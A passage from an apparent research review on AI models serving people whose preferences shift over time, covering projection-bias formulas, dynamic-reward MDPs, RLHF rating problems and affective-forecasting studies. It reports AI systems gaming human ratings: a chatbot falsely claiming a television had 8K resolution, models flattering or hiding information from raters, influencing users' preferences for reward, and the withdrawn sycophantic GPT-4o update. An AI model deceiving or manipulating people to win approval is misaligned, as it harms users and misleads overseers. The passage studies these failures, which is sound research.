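Some positions give neither preference complete authority. In the simplest, the assistant tells the principal what it knows and then does what she says. It might tell the office worker that people who order snacks when hungry tend to choose more chocolate than people who have just eaten, ask whether she still wants the bar, and order it if she says yes.

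A warning from the assistant before she orders a snack leaves the decision with her and gives her a chance to correct her mistake. It works best when she lacks a fact, and less well when her mistake comes from hunger. People also tend to trust their own imagination over other people's reports, as the speed-dating experiment found. A warning can steer her as well as inform her, since the assistant chooses which facts to mention and how to word them. If she has to read a warning before every snack order, she will soon stop reading them.

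A more cautious assistant would act only when both the present and later selves accept the action. Carroll and colleagues propose a version of this rule, in which a policy for the assistant is acceptable only if the person would prefer it to inaction under every set of preferences she could come to have. This prevents the assistant from favoring one self at another's expense, but it can rule out every action. If Derek now wants to be a poet but would hate it later, the assistant can't encourage him at all, because his later self would object.

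Doing nothing also favors one self over the other. If Alice wants a burger on Friday and the assistant does nothing, her earlier self gets what she asked for. The rule doesn't settle which snack the office worker should get. Hungry or full, she would rather have either snack than nothing, so both are acceptable. Looking for an option that is better for one self and no worse for the other doesn't help, because the bar is better for her hungry self and the apple is better for her full one.

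The third position is to follow the person's own rule for such conflicts. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in a reply to Parfit, argues that a person chooses among her desires by some principle that she regards as expressing who she is. On this view, the office worker is more than a series of selves with competing claims, because she can decide how to settle them. She might tell her assistant to let her change a food order at any time but make her wait a day before cancelling a gym membership. Alice might tell the assistant to ignore late-night requests for fast food but accept a change to the whole arrangement if she asks for it on two separate mornings.

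Following such a rule respects her authority more than using weights somebody else chose, and she can adjust it as she learns where she tends to go wrong. People with bipolar disorder who write self-binding directives often know from earlier episodes which of their wishes to distrust. But a person may later reject her own rule. If Alice says on Friday night that she no longer accepts the two-mornings condition, the assistant faces the same conflict over the rule itself. A rule she has repeatedly endorsed, both when calm and when tempted, has more authority than one she wrote in a single moment of resolve, though it still may not cover a conflict she never imagined.

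Many people will never write a rule, and for them Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should answer to the ideal of a good assistant rather than to the person's preferences at any one time. Human secretaries already work under such standards. They question an order that looks like a mistake, but they don't swap the boss's lunch for a healthier one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate and agree on these standards. That would give an assistant a default, but those people would first have to decide when it may overrule a stated wish, a question on which Dworkin and Dresser disagreed.

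## Formal models of an assistant whose principal's preferences change

The projection bias model predicts what a hungry person will say about a snack she will eat when full. An assistant that knew the strength of her bias could work backwards from her answer to what the snack will actually be worth to her.

### Inverting the α formula

Solving the model's equation for the true later value gives

u(c, s) = (ũ − αu(c, s′)) / (1 − α)

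At half past four, the office worker tells her assistant that a chocolate bar would be worth 10 to her now, and that she expects it to be worth 6 after lunch next Tuesday. An apple is worth 5 to her at any time. If α, the weight her forecast gives to the bar's current value, is 0.5, the bar will actually be worth (6 − 0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 2 to her then. The assistant orders the apple, which leaves her 3 points better off than the bar would.

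If she has no bias, however, the bar really will be worth 6, and the assistant has overruled her and given her something worse. She says the same thing in both cases. Her report provides one equation with two unknowns, α and the later value, and every row of this table satisfies it.

| α | Value of the bar after lunch | Better snack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | Bar |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | Bar |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | Either |
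| 0.3 | 4.3 | Apple |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Apple |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | Apple |

The apple is better whenever α is above 0.2, and all the laboratory estimates of the bias are above that. But those estimates are group averages, mostly from studies of mugs and dull tasks, and this woman may forecast her appetite well.

With α at 0.5, the formula also doubles any error in her report. If she had carelessly said 8 instead of 6, the assistant would have inferred a value of 6 and ordered the bar.

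Asking the question just after lunch would help, but repeating it at half past four would not. After lunch, she would be full both when she answers and when she eats, so α drops out of the equation. Suppose she is asked after lunch on Wednesday and gives a value of 2 to a bar she would eat after lunch on Thursday. Her α is then (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. If she gives it a value of 6, her α is 0. The question should be about Thursday's snack because present bias could affect her answer about a bar she can eat immediately.

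While she is full, the assistant can also ask what a bar would be worth to her on a hungry afternoon. With α at 0.5, she will say 6 instead of 10. Under the model, her two predictions always add up to the two true values (6 + 6 = 2 + 10), because the errors cancel. If her actual answers don't, her bias may be stronger in one direction, her tastes may have changed between the questions, or the equation may not describe her.

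### Inferring tastes and errors together

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that different preferences can lead to the same best behaviour, in which case observing that behaviour cannot distinguish them. How much ambiguity remains depends on how the observer assumes people make decisions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses this ambiguity for people whose preferences can reverse as an outcome gets closer.

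One response is to estimate the preferences and the errors together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for choices in a simple grid world, using a program that assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases. If a bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing the option she prefers, a program that treats every mistake as random may wrongly infer that she doesn't prefer it. The joint method keeps every explanation that fits, with a probability for each. For the snack, this would be safer than a single corrected value, since the assistant could treat 6 and 2 as equally likely until it learned more.

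A person's bias can make her preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can try for one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her behaviour. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows about her optimism can tell which one it is.

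But every method needs assumptions about how people err. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that favouring simple explanations is not enough to rule out absurd ones that fit the same behaviour, such as that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Asking the office worker after lunch helps only because we assume that people who are full can judge what a snack is worth to a full person.

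The office worker's answers may also reflect what she thinks her assistant can do. If she thinks it always picks bruised apples, her low rating for an apple is weak evidence of her taste in fruit. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who trusts the car to drive well may prefer the short road, and someone who doesn't may prefer the long one, although both want to arrive quickly and safely. In an experiment, the researchers changed people's stated preferences by changing their beliefs about a system's abilities.

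*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead proposes influencing people to state their preferences in the way a learning method already assumes. An assistant might ask the office worker to answer as if she had just eaten. She would still be hungry, though, and the mug experiments suggest that putting people in the right state works better than instructing them.

### When actions change the person

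All of these methods treat the office worker's later preference as something to discover. Carroll and colleagues model an assistant that can also change it.

These models start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe decisions made in sequence. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The aim is to find the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

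In the *dynamic-reward* version, or DR-MDP, the scoring can change too. The model has five parts:

- s, the state of the world (in the α model, s was the state of the person).
- θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- a, the assistant's action.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after that action.
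- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

Each reward function can score any step, including one that happens when the person is in a different state. For example, on Monday Alice gives a low score to eating a burger on Friday, although she will want one then.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best according to all of them, the assistant can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which of those reward functions should count when comparing policies.

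Whether the snack order is ambiguous depends on how the designers describe hunger. If they treat it as a fact about the situation, one fixed reward function values a bar at 10 when the office worker is hungry and 2 when she is full, and the apple is the right order. If they instead learn one reward function from her answers at half past four and another from her answers after lunch, the two functions value Tuesday's bar at 6 and 2, so whether to order it depends on which function is used.

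If a model treats hunger as a change in the reward function, a simple forecasting error looks like a conflict of values. Carroll and colleagues doubt that hunger or a change of belief should normally count as such a change, but they leave the choice open because current learning methods don't separate these influences from preferences. Designers who don't separate them may end up debating whether the person's earlier or later self has authority, when asking the person again after lunch would have settled the matter.

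### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The central example in the paper is a clearer case of changed values. At each step, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, and the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. We can take the scores for doing nothing from another example in the paper with the same structure: +10 from ordinary Bob and −100 from the conspiracy theorist.

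Suppose the assistant maximises the total score, where Bob scores each step by his preferences at that time. He gives the first conspiracy theory −100 and each later one 100. Over H steps, showing him one at every step gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing gives 10H.

| Steps | Always showing them | Always doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
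| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The assistant scores higher by influencing Bob once the horizon reaches three steps. A stronger objection from ordinary Bob would only raise this threshold. If he scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, the threshold would be 13 steps. He could exaggerate further to protect himself over longer horizons, but conspiracy-theorist Bob could exaggerate too.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with two reward functions, no randomness and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, influencing the person is the best policy whenever the horizon is long enough.

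Shortening the horizon protects Bob, but it can expose people to other kinds of influence. Clickbait pleases readers immediately but later leaves them disillusioned with the site. A system that optimizes only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can account for this later reaction. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to make people addicted.

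It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A video site's system might choose each recommendation separately, picking the video predicted to lead to the longest viewing session. If the site keeps retraining the system on the results, the system can in theory end up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session.

We can reach opposite judgments about the same numbers when the story behind them changes. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at +100 and wishes the trainer would nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the assistant to leave Bob alone. A rule based only on the scores and transitions cannot do both, because they are identical in the two cases, so designers have to judge what kind of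 change is taking place.

### Scoring by the earlier or the later preference

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. *Initial reward* scores every step by the preferences the person starts with, so it corresponds to the query-time intention. *Real-time reward*, the objective used in the table for Bob, scores each step by the preferences she has at that step, which are her outcome-time preferences. *Final reward* scores every step by the preferences she has at the end, which is closest to her retrospective evaluation.

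Initial reward protects ordinary Bob at every horizon, because he always objects. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to win him back if he loses interest. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*. Asking him for his preferences again from time to time may not end the lock-in, since the assistant has kept him in a state where he asks for more. Similarly, if a user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot could harm him by encouraging patterns he would otherwise have come to question.

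An assistant that maximizes initial reward could leave Derek, the would-be poet, with no limit on how miserable he later becomes. He would score his life as a poet at −10 per step, but the assistant ignores those scores, however low they are. His case also shows that an assistant can have a reason to change people even if it ignores their later preferences. It changes Derek because that is the way to achieve what he wanted at the start.

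Real-time reward would spare Derek, but it gives the assistant an incentive to influence Bob. It can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another example from the paper, a person at first gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, he gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15 points, while influencing him twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self scores both options higher. Adding up scores from different selves assumes that a point means the same to each of them.

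Under final reward, influencing Bob becomes worthwhile even sooner. The assistant needs to show him conspiracy theories only once, because he becomes a conspiracy theorist and then scores that step at +100. If the assistant had done nothing, ordinary Bob would have scored the step at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF for language models resembles this objective, since people judge the outputs after reading them. A model can then earn more reward by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

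### Five attempts to limit influence

The other five objectives mostly try to prevent unwanted influence or to avoid choosing between the earlier and later self.

| Objective | How it judges the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had at each step if the assistant had done nothing | It can't reward helping her improve on that path, and would still push Derek into poetry |
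| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at each step, considering only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | It often leaves the assistant with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | By her current preferences, one step at a time | It allows clickbait and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the set |
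| ParetoUD | By whether every self she could become prefers the policy to inaction | It often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues call the test in the last row *unambiguous desirability*, and a policy that ties with inaction passes it. The assistant must choose a passing policy that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another.

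The rule can permit useful help when different versions of a person agree only that the status quo is worst. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Once in either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor thinks that choosing neither is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Suppose the assistant could send Bob an article debunking a conspiracy theory. Ordinary Bob scores the article at 30 and inaction at 10, but the conspiracy theorist he could become scores them at −150 and −100. The rule forbids the article because the conspiracy theorist prefers inaction, even though he will exist only if the assistant creates him. A more persuasive assistant could turn Bob into more kinds of people, each with a veto, so the rule tends to permit less help as the assistant's power to influence him grows.

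### Constraints on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, which they expect will lead it to recommend inaction in many real situations. In their 2026 extension of the DR-MDP, an assistant tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. They model her beliefs separately from her preferences, and distinguish what the assistant does from how it presents information and asks questions.

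One of their limits requires the person's dissatisfaction with what happened to be below a set tolerance at the end of the period. On its own, this would not protect Bob, since he ends up as a satisfied conspiracy theorist. Another limit forbids the assistant from making the person's factual beliefs less accurate in expectation, which would help Bob if the theories are false.

They also propose a budget for influence. Designers choose a baseline, such as minimal intervention, and measure how far the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy differ from those under the baseline. They cap both the difference at any one step and the total over time. If ordinary Bob is at 0 and the conspiracy theorist is at 1, a cap of 0.2 rules out a policy that is certain to convert him.

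However, the formula compares only averages, so it can miss large changes in preferences. A policy with a 10% chance of completely converting Bob shifts his expected preferences by only 0.1, which is within the cap. A policy that pushed half its users to one political extreme and half to the other might not shift the average. Measuring the whole distribution of preferences instead of its average would detect both.

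The budget doesn't settle the difference between Bob and Diana either. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system could be compared with a human tutor, and by the same reasoning Diana's trainer could be compared with a human trainer who nudges clients. Designers would then make the moral judgement when they choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework depends on such choices, and argue that it makes them explicit. They also warn against a no-intervention baseline when a person's existing path includes something like addiction.

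Much other recent work leaves the question of authority aside and tries to track what people want now. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an assistant keeps a memory of its user's preferences and revises it when, for example, her favourite drink changes. The paper's formal model defines the best action by the hidden preferences the user has when she gives an instruction. This works well when the result arrives at once. But if she orders a snack for next week, the best choice is still defined by what she wants when she orders it, which may differ from what she wants when it arrives.

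Models have difficulty keeping up even with preference changes that have already happened. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests models on long simulated conversations in which the testers know when each preference changed and why. All 25 frontier models tested sometimes answered using a preference that the user had since dropped.

The identification problem recurs in records of real behaviour. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 records of users' interest in particular categories over time. Users kept returning to the same category in 77% of the records, their interest faded in 13%, and it was a short burst in 1%. A burst might reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest, and a system can't distinguish the two from the burst alone.

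### Act now, ask again or keep the choice open

Kanwal and Tran recommend that an assistant keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. The snack order shows when the benefits of this outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose the assistant thinks two explanations of her report are equally likely. Either she forecasts correctly and the bar will be worth 6, or her α is 0.5 and it will be worth 2. The apple is worth 5 in both cases.

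If the assistant orders the bar now, the expected value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Ordering the apple gives 5. If it waits and asks her after lunch tomorrow, it can order whichever snack is better, which gives 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 before the cost of delay. The caterer charges more for late orders, so let that cost be 0.3.

The assistant could also order now from a caterer that allows swaps on the day. Suppose the trouble of swapping reduces the value to her by 0.4, and she likes her snack 0.2 less because she can exchange it, just as the photography students liked their prints less when they could exchange them. If she starts with the bar, she keeps it half the time and swaps it half the time, so the expected value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.6 − 0.2 = 5.1.

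| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Orders the bar now, with no swaps | 4.0 |
| Orders the apple now, with no swaps | 5.0 |
| Asks again while she is hungry, then orders the apple | 4.7 |
| Asks after lunch tomorrow, then orders | 5.2 |
| Orders the bar now, with a right to swap | 5.1 |
| Orders the apple now, with a right to swap | 5.1 |

Asking after lunch is best at this delay penalty. If the penalty is more than 0.4, the reversible order is better. If the assistant becomes 95% sure that she forecasts correctly, it should order the bar without asking, which is then worth 5.8, compared with 5.65 for asking.

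If she has the right to swap, starting with the bar or the apple gives the same result in this example, so the assistant can follow her instruction without losing any points. Without that right, following the instruction scores one point lower than overruling her. She may also mind being overruled, and if that bothers her by more than 1 point, the assistant should order the bar even when it can neither ask nor allow a swap.

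These odds make sense because there is a fact about how much she will enjoy the bar. If she might give up dairy before Tuesday, the assistant would first have to decide whether to base the numbers on her present values or her later ones.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant doesn't influence her answer. Suppose the assistant's score is her rating of the snack on the day, minus any penalty for delay. If praising chocolate all week could get her to rate the bar at 7 after lunch, then praising and waiting would score 6.7, more than any row in the table. The assistant's designers could remove this incentive by using her later answer to choose the snack, but not to score the assistant. The wording of the question could still sway her by accident.

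## Evidence from AI systems trained or asked to anticipate later judgements

The office worker could rate her snack after eating it, but language model developers usually collect ratings before anyone knows how the response worked out. In RLHF, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model* to predict which responses people will prefer, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the request was for advice on which television to buy, the rater has to guess how the advice would work out.

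The rating therefore includes a forecast, and the response can influence that forecast. A chatbot that makes a bad television sound good can get a better rating than one that admits the television's faults, because the rater hasn't used the television yet. Raters may also have to guess how capable the finished system will be. Dandekar and colleagues found in simulations that training usually worked best when raters judged this accurately, and that assuming the system would act perfectly often made the result worse.

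### Rating after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a chatbot. A customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a language model simulates how the purchase turns out. The chatbot's claims can still affect what the customer buys. But the simulator's information about the product does not come from those claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by misrepresenting the product. The simulator may make mistakes, but they will not systematically favour a chatbot that exaggerates.

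The paper also shows mathematically how far ahead the rater needs to look. Suppose each later step is worth between r_min and r_max to the customer, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the rater sees only the first N steps, the difference in value between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and values between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The calculation scores every step by one fixed set of preferences. Looking further ahead therefore gives the rater more facts but does not help if the customer's tastes change.

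In the main test, a shop offers three versions of a product such as a television. The chatbot can see each version's features, but the customer can't. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. *True utility* is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

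In one example, two televisions, priced at $1,860 and $1,438, had 8K resolution, and the listing for a third, priced at $1,010, did not state its resolution. After ordinary training, the chatbot told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer chose it. After training with simulated outcomes, the chatbot recommended the $1,438 set, which gave a true utility of 1. The $1,860 set would have given a utility of 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

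Another language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. In one version of the experiment, ordinary training raised the average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes gave a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. To check the model's ratings, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to compare two chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. Ten scenarios are a small sample, however, and a model that agreed with people three quarters of the time would match them in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

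Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each version. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

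| | Ordinary training | Training with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Among people who used the ordinary chatbot, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility. The difference between the chatbots after the outcome is large, and when the participants are real, it does not depend on the artificial rater.

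Only the participants' knowledge of a product's features changed between the two ratings. They never watched the television, and the experimenters had told them what to want. The study therefore shows that a rating based on a false belief about the product can be badly wrong, but it doesn't test whether people mispredict their feelings. For example, it would count someone as fully satisfied if she got the 8K screen she asked for, even if she stopped noticing it after a month.

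A rater who learns how a choice turned out may still not know whether another option would have been better. When a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 machine and would have found that it had the right racks, but, like the office worker who received only one of the snacks, would have had nothing to compare it with. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the rater the features of every option, which addresses this problem but is rarely possible outside a simulation.

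Developers could apply the method to feelings by letting people use a purchase for a month before rating the advice. That would be slow, and it would resemble the final-reward objective, which can reward an assistant for changing the person who gives the rating. Simulating the month would be quicker but require a model that can predict how people will feel.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

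OpenAI had trouble with short-term ratings in ChatGPT, which millions of people were using. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

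OpenAI wrote that, in an update to ChatGPT, it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good test results and the users' reactions.

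OpenAI's account of its own mistake does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because the company made several changes at once and did not report a test that separated their effects. It also did not report whether users who had liked a response regretted following it a month later. The episode is better evidence that immediate approval can hide a fault than that users mispredicted their own feelings.

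OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when someone regrets an impulsive decision a week later, but it would not have protected Alice, because her assistant soothed her until she was content with fast food.

Researchers can measure longer-term effects without using them as a training target. *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on chatgpt* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an analysis of real use with a four-week randomised trial of nearly 1,000 people. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, but people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. heise online's *OpenAI study* quotes the researchers' concern that an emotionally engaging chatbot could provide companionship and still undermine a person's long-term well-being.

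### Ratings that change between sessions

A rater may answer the same question differently the next time, even when she doesn't have to predict an outcome. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

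Participants could complete up to five sessions, with as many as three days between them. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognise. Their results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and they did so more often when each patient had more in their favour. A rate of 20% is more than halfway to chance, since random answers would differ from the usual one only about 34% to 38% of the time, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one.

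Keswani and colleagues also inferred a decision rule from each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often the rules from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. They then grouped participants by how consistent their answers and inferred rules were. The 153 participants who were inconsistent on both were the hardest to predict. A model trained on each participant's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most consistent group.

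Some of that extra error is unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer one time in five, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong one time in five on that comparison. The change in error over time is more informative. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, and its errors for the unsteady group grew with time in three of four tests. If people had only varied their answers at random, at a constant rate, the errors should not have grown.

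The steadier participants tended to rely on fewer of the facts in later sessions. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or worked out which facts mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore a shortcut and follow a considered change of view, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

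The changes show that a query-time intention can depend on the day the question is asked, even when the question and the available facts stay the same. No participant saw how a transplant turned out, so the changes are not evidence that anyone forecast badly. The participants were members of the public who judged imaginary cases over about two weeks at most. Doctors, or people with more at stake, might answer more consistently.

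### Giving biased ratings less weight

Some ratings may be unreliable for a reason that an outsider can recognise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, developed a way to give these ratings less influence on the reward model. RLHF commonly assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(−w(r_A − r_B)))

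Here r_A and r_B are the values of the two responses to the rater, and w measures how reliably she picks the better one. Developers usually use the same w for every rating. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate D, the probability that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − D)))

The threshold t sets how much suspicion it takes to reduce the weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With t at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. Under the formula, a rater whose choice has a weight of 0.02 is almost equally likely to choose either response, so her choice is very weak evidence of which one is better.

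They tested the method on questions designed to provoke reasoning errors, such as judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on data in which the "rater" often preferred the biased answer. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time on the larger of two question sets.

| Biased ratings for each correct one | Correct answers after ordinary training | Correct answers after weighted training |
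|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement is large, but the researchers created the biased ratings themselves by marking the wrong answer as preferred, and real raters' mistakes are less uniform. The method also depends on the judging model recognising the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For four kinds it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point.

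Such a judge would find hunger hard to detect, because the words "a chocolate bar, please" look the same whether the person is hungry or has just eaten. If the judge were given the time of day and discounted every order from a hungry person, the reward model would learn mainly from people who had eaten. It would then choose better snacks for after lunch but worse ones for half past four.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in reinterpreting what people say they prefer. They defend the method by saying it applies only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence is strong for probability puzzles, which have a right answer, but weaker for an order of chocolate, since correcting for hunger would have failed in the snack experiment.

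### Predicting one person's later feelings

An assistant might avoid these problems if it could predict its principal's feelings more accurately than she can. A fair test would record her forecast and the assistant's before an event, then ask her how she felt afterwards. It would also compare both forecasts with a simple benchmark, such as the average of other people's reports. No published test of a language model appears to do all this.

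*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* gives an idea of the human accuracy a model would have to beat. Participants forecast their feelings for the coming week, reported them at moments during the week and summarised them at the end. Their forecasts of negative feelings were on average 16 points higher than their reports at the time, but only 8 points higher than their summaries. Their forecasts of positive feelings were 3 points higher than their reports at the time and did not differ reliably from their summaries.

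A program could remove the average error in the negative forecasts by subtracting 16 points from each one, without knowing anything about the person. A language model should have to predict more accurately than both this program and the person. Subtracting the same amount from every forecast would leave her ranking of unpleasant options unchanged, so it would do little to help her choose between them.

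The 8-point difference between the two comparisons also matters for training. Training a model to match people's summaries would teach it to predict what they remember, which may differ from what they felt.

Outsiders can predict what someone will do better than that person can. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews evidence that people underestimate how long their tasks will take, overestimate how generous they will be and expect to carry out intentions they later abandon. People who predict someone else's exam score or generosity tend to be more accurate, partly because they consider how such cases usually turn out. An assistant that had seen the office worker cancel three gym memberships could do the same. But outsiders can also be too hopeful, and the paper found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals.

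Language models have predicted some group results well. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, researchers asked GPT-4 to forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, about the same as the 0.87 for 119 human experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was 0.07. Even a perfect forecast of group results would not show whether the office worker would rather have the apple.

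In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 people and asked it to answer a social survey as that person would. The model matched about 69% of their answers. When the same people repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The researchers report the model's accuracy as 85%, because 69 is about 85% of 81.

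That is a good result for a model that had not seen the survey answers. But if an assistant can ask the person, her own answer today would be a better guide to what she will say in two weeks. The survey also mostly measured attitudes and background facts, which change slowly, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could predict a change that the person herself fails to foresee. A model that accurately imitates the hungry office worker might order the chocolate too.

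Other results for individuals are weaker. In a 2025 mega-study, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their *digital twins*, models built from those people's answers to several hundred earlier questions, across 19 new studies. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less.

A model may also repeat the person's mistakes. Liu and Kirshner, in *The Futures Too Bright*, found that GPT-4 was too optimistic when forecasting outcomes for individual people. The bias shrank when the same data were presented as a forecast about something other than a person. Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*, compared the emotional tone of questions with that of three models' replies. People were positive about their personal futures,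 and the models tended to match the tone of the questions. The study, a conference poster, did not measure whether anyone became more optimistic after reading the replies. Still, if the office worker asks cheerfully whether she will love living in Lisbon, a reply that matches her mood is a poor check on her forecast.

Liu and Kirshner tested a model that is now several generations old. Newer models may be less biased, but researchers would still need to test them against later reports from the same people. *Hi-EF* (2024) is a benchmark for "emotion forecasting", which here means predicting one person's next emotion in a conversation from the recent context and the other person's emotional state. This is useful for a system that has to respond tactfully, but the benchmark covers only the short term and does not include people's own forecasts.

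### Predicting what patients would want

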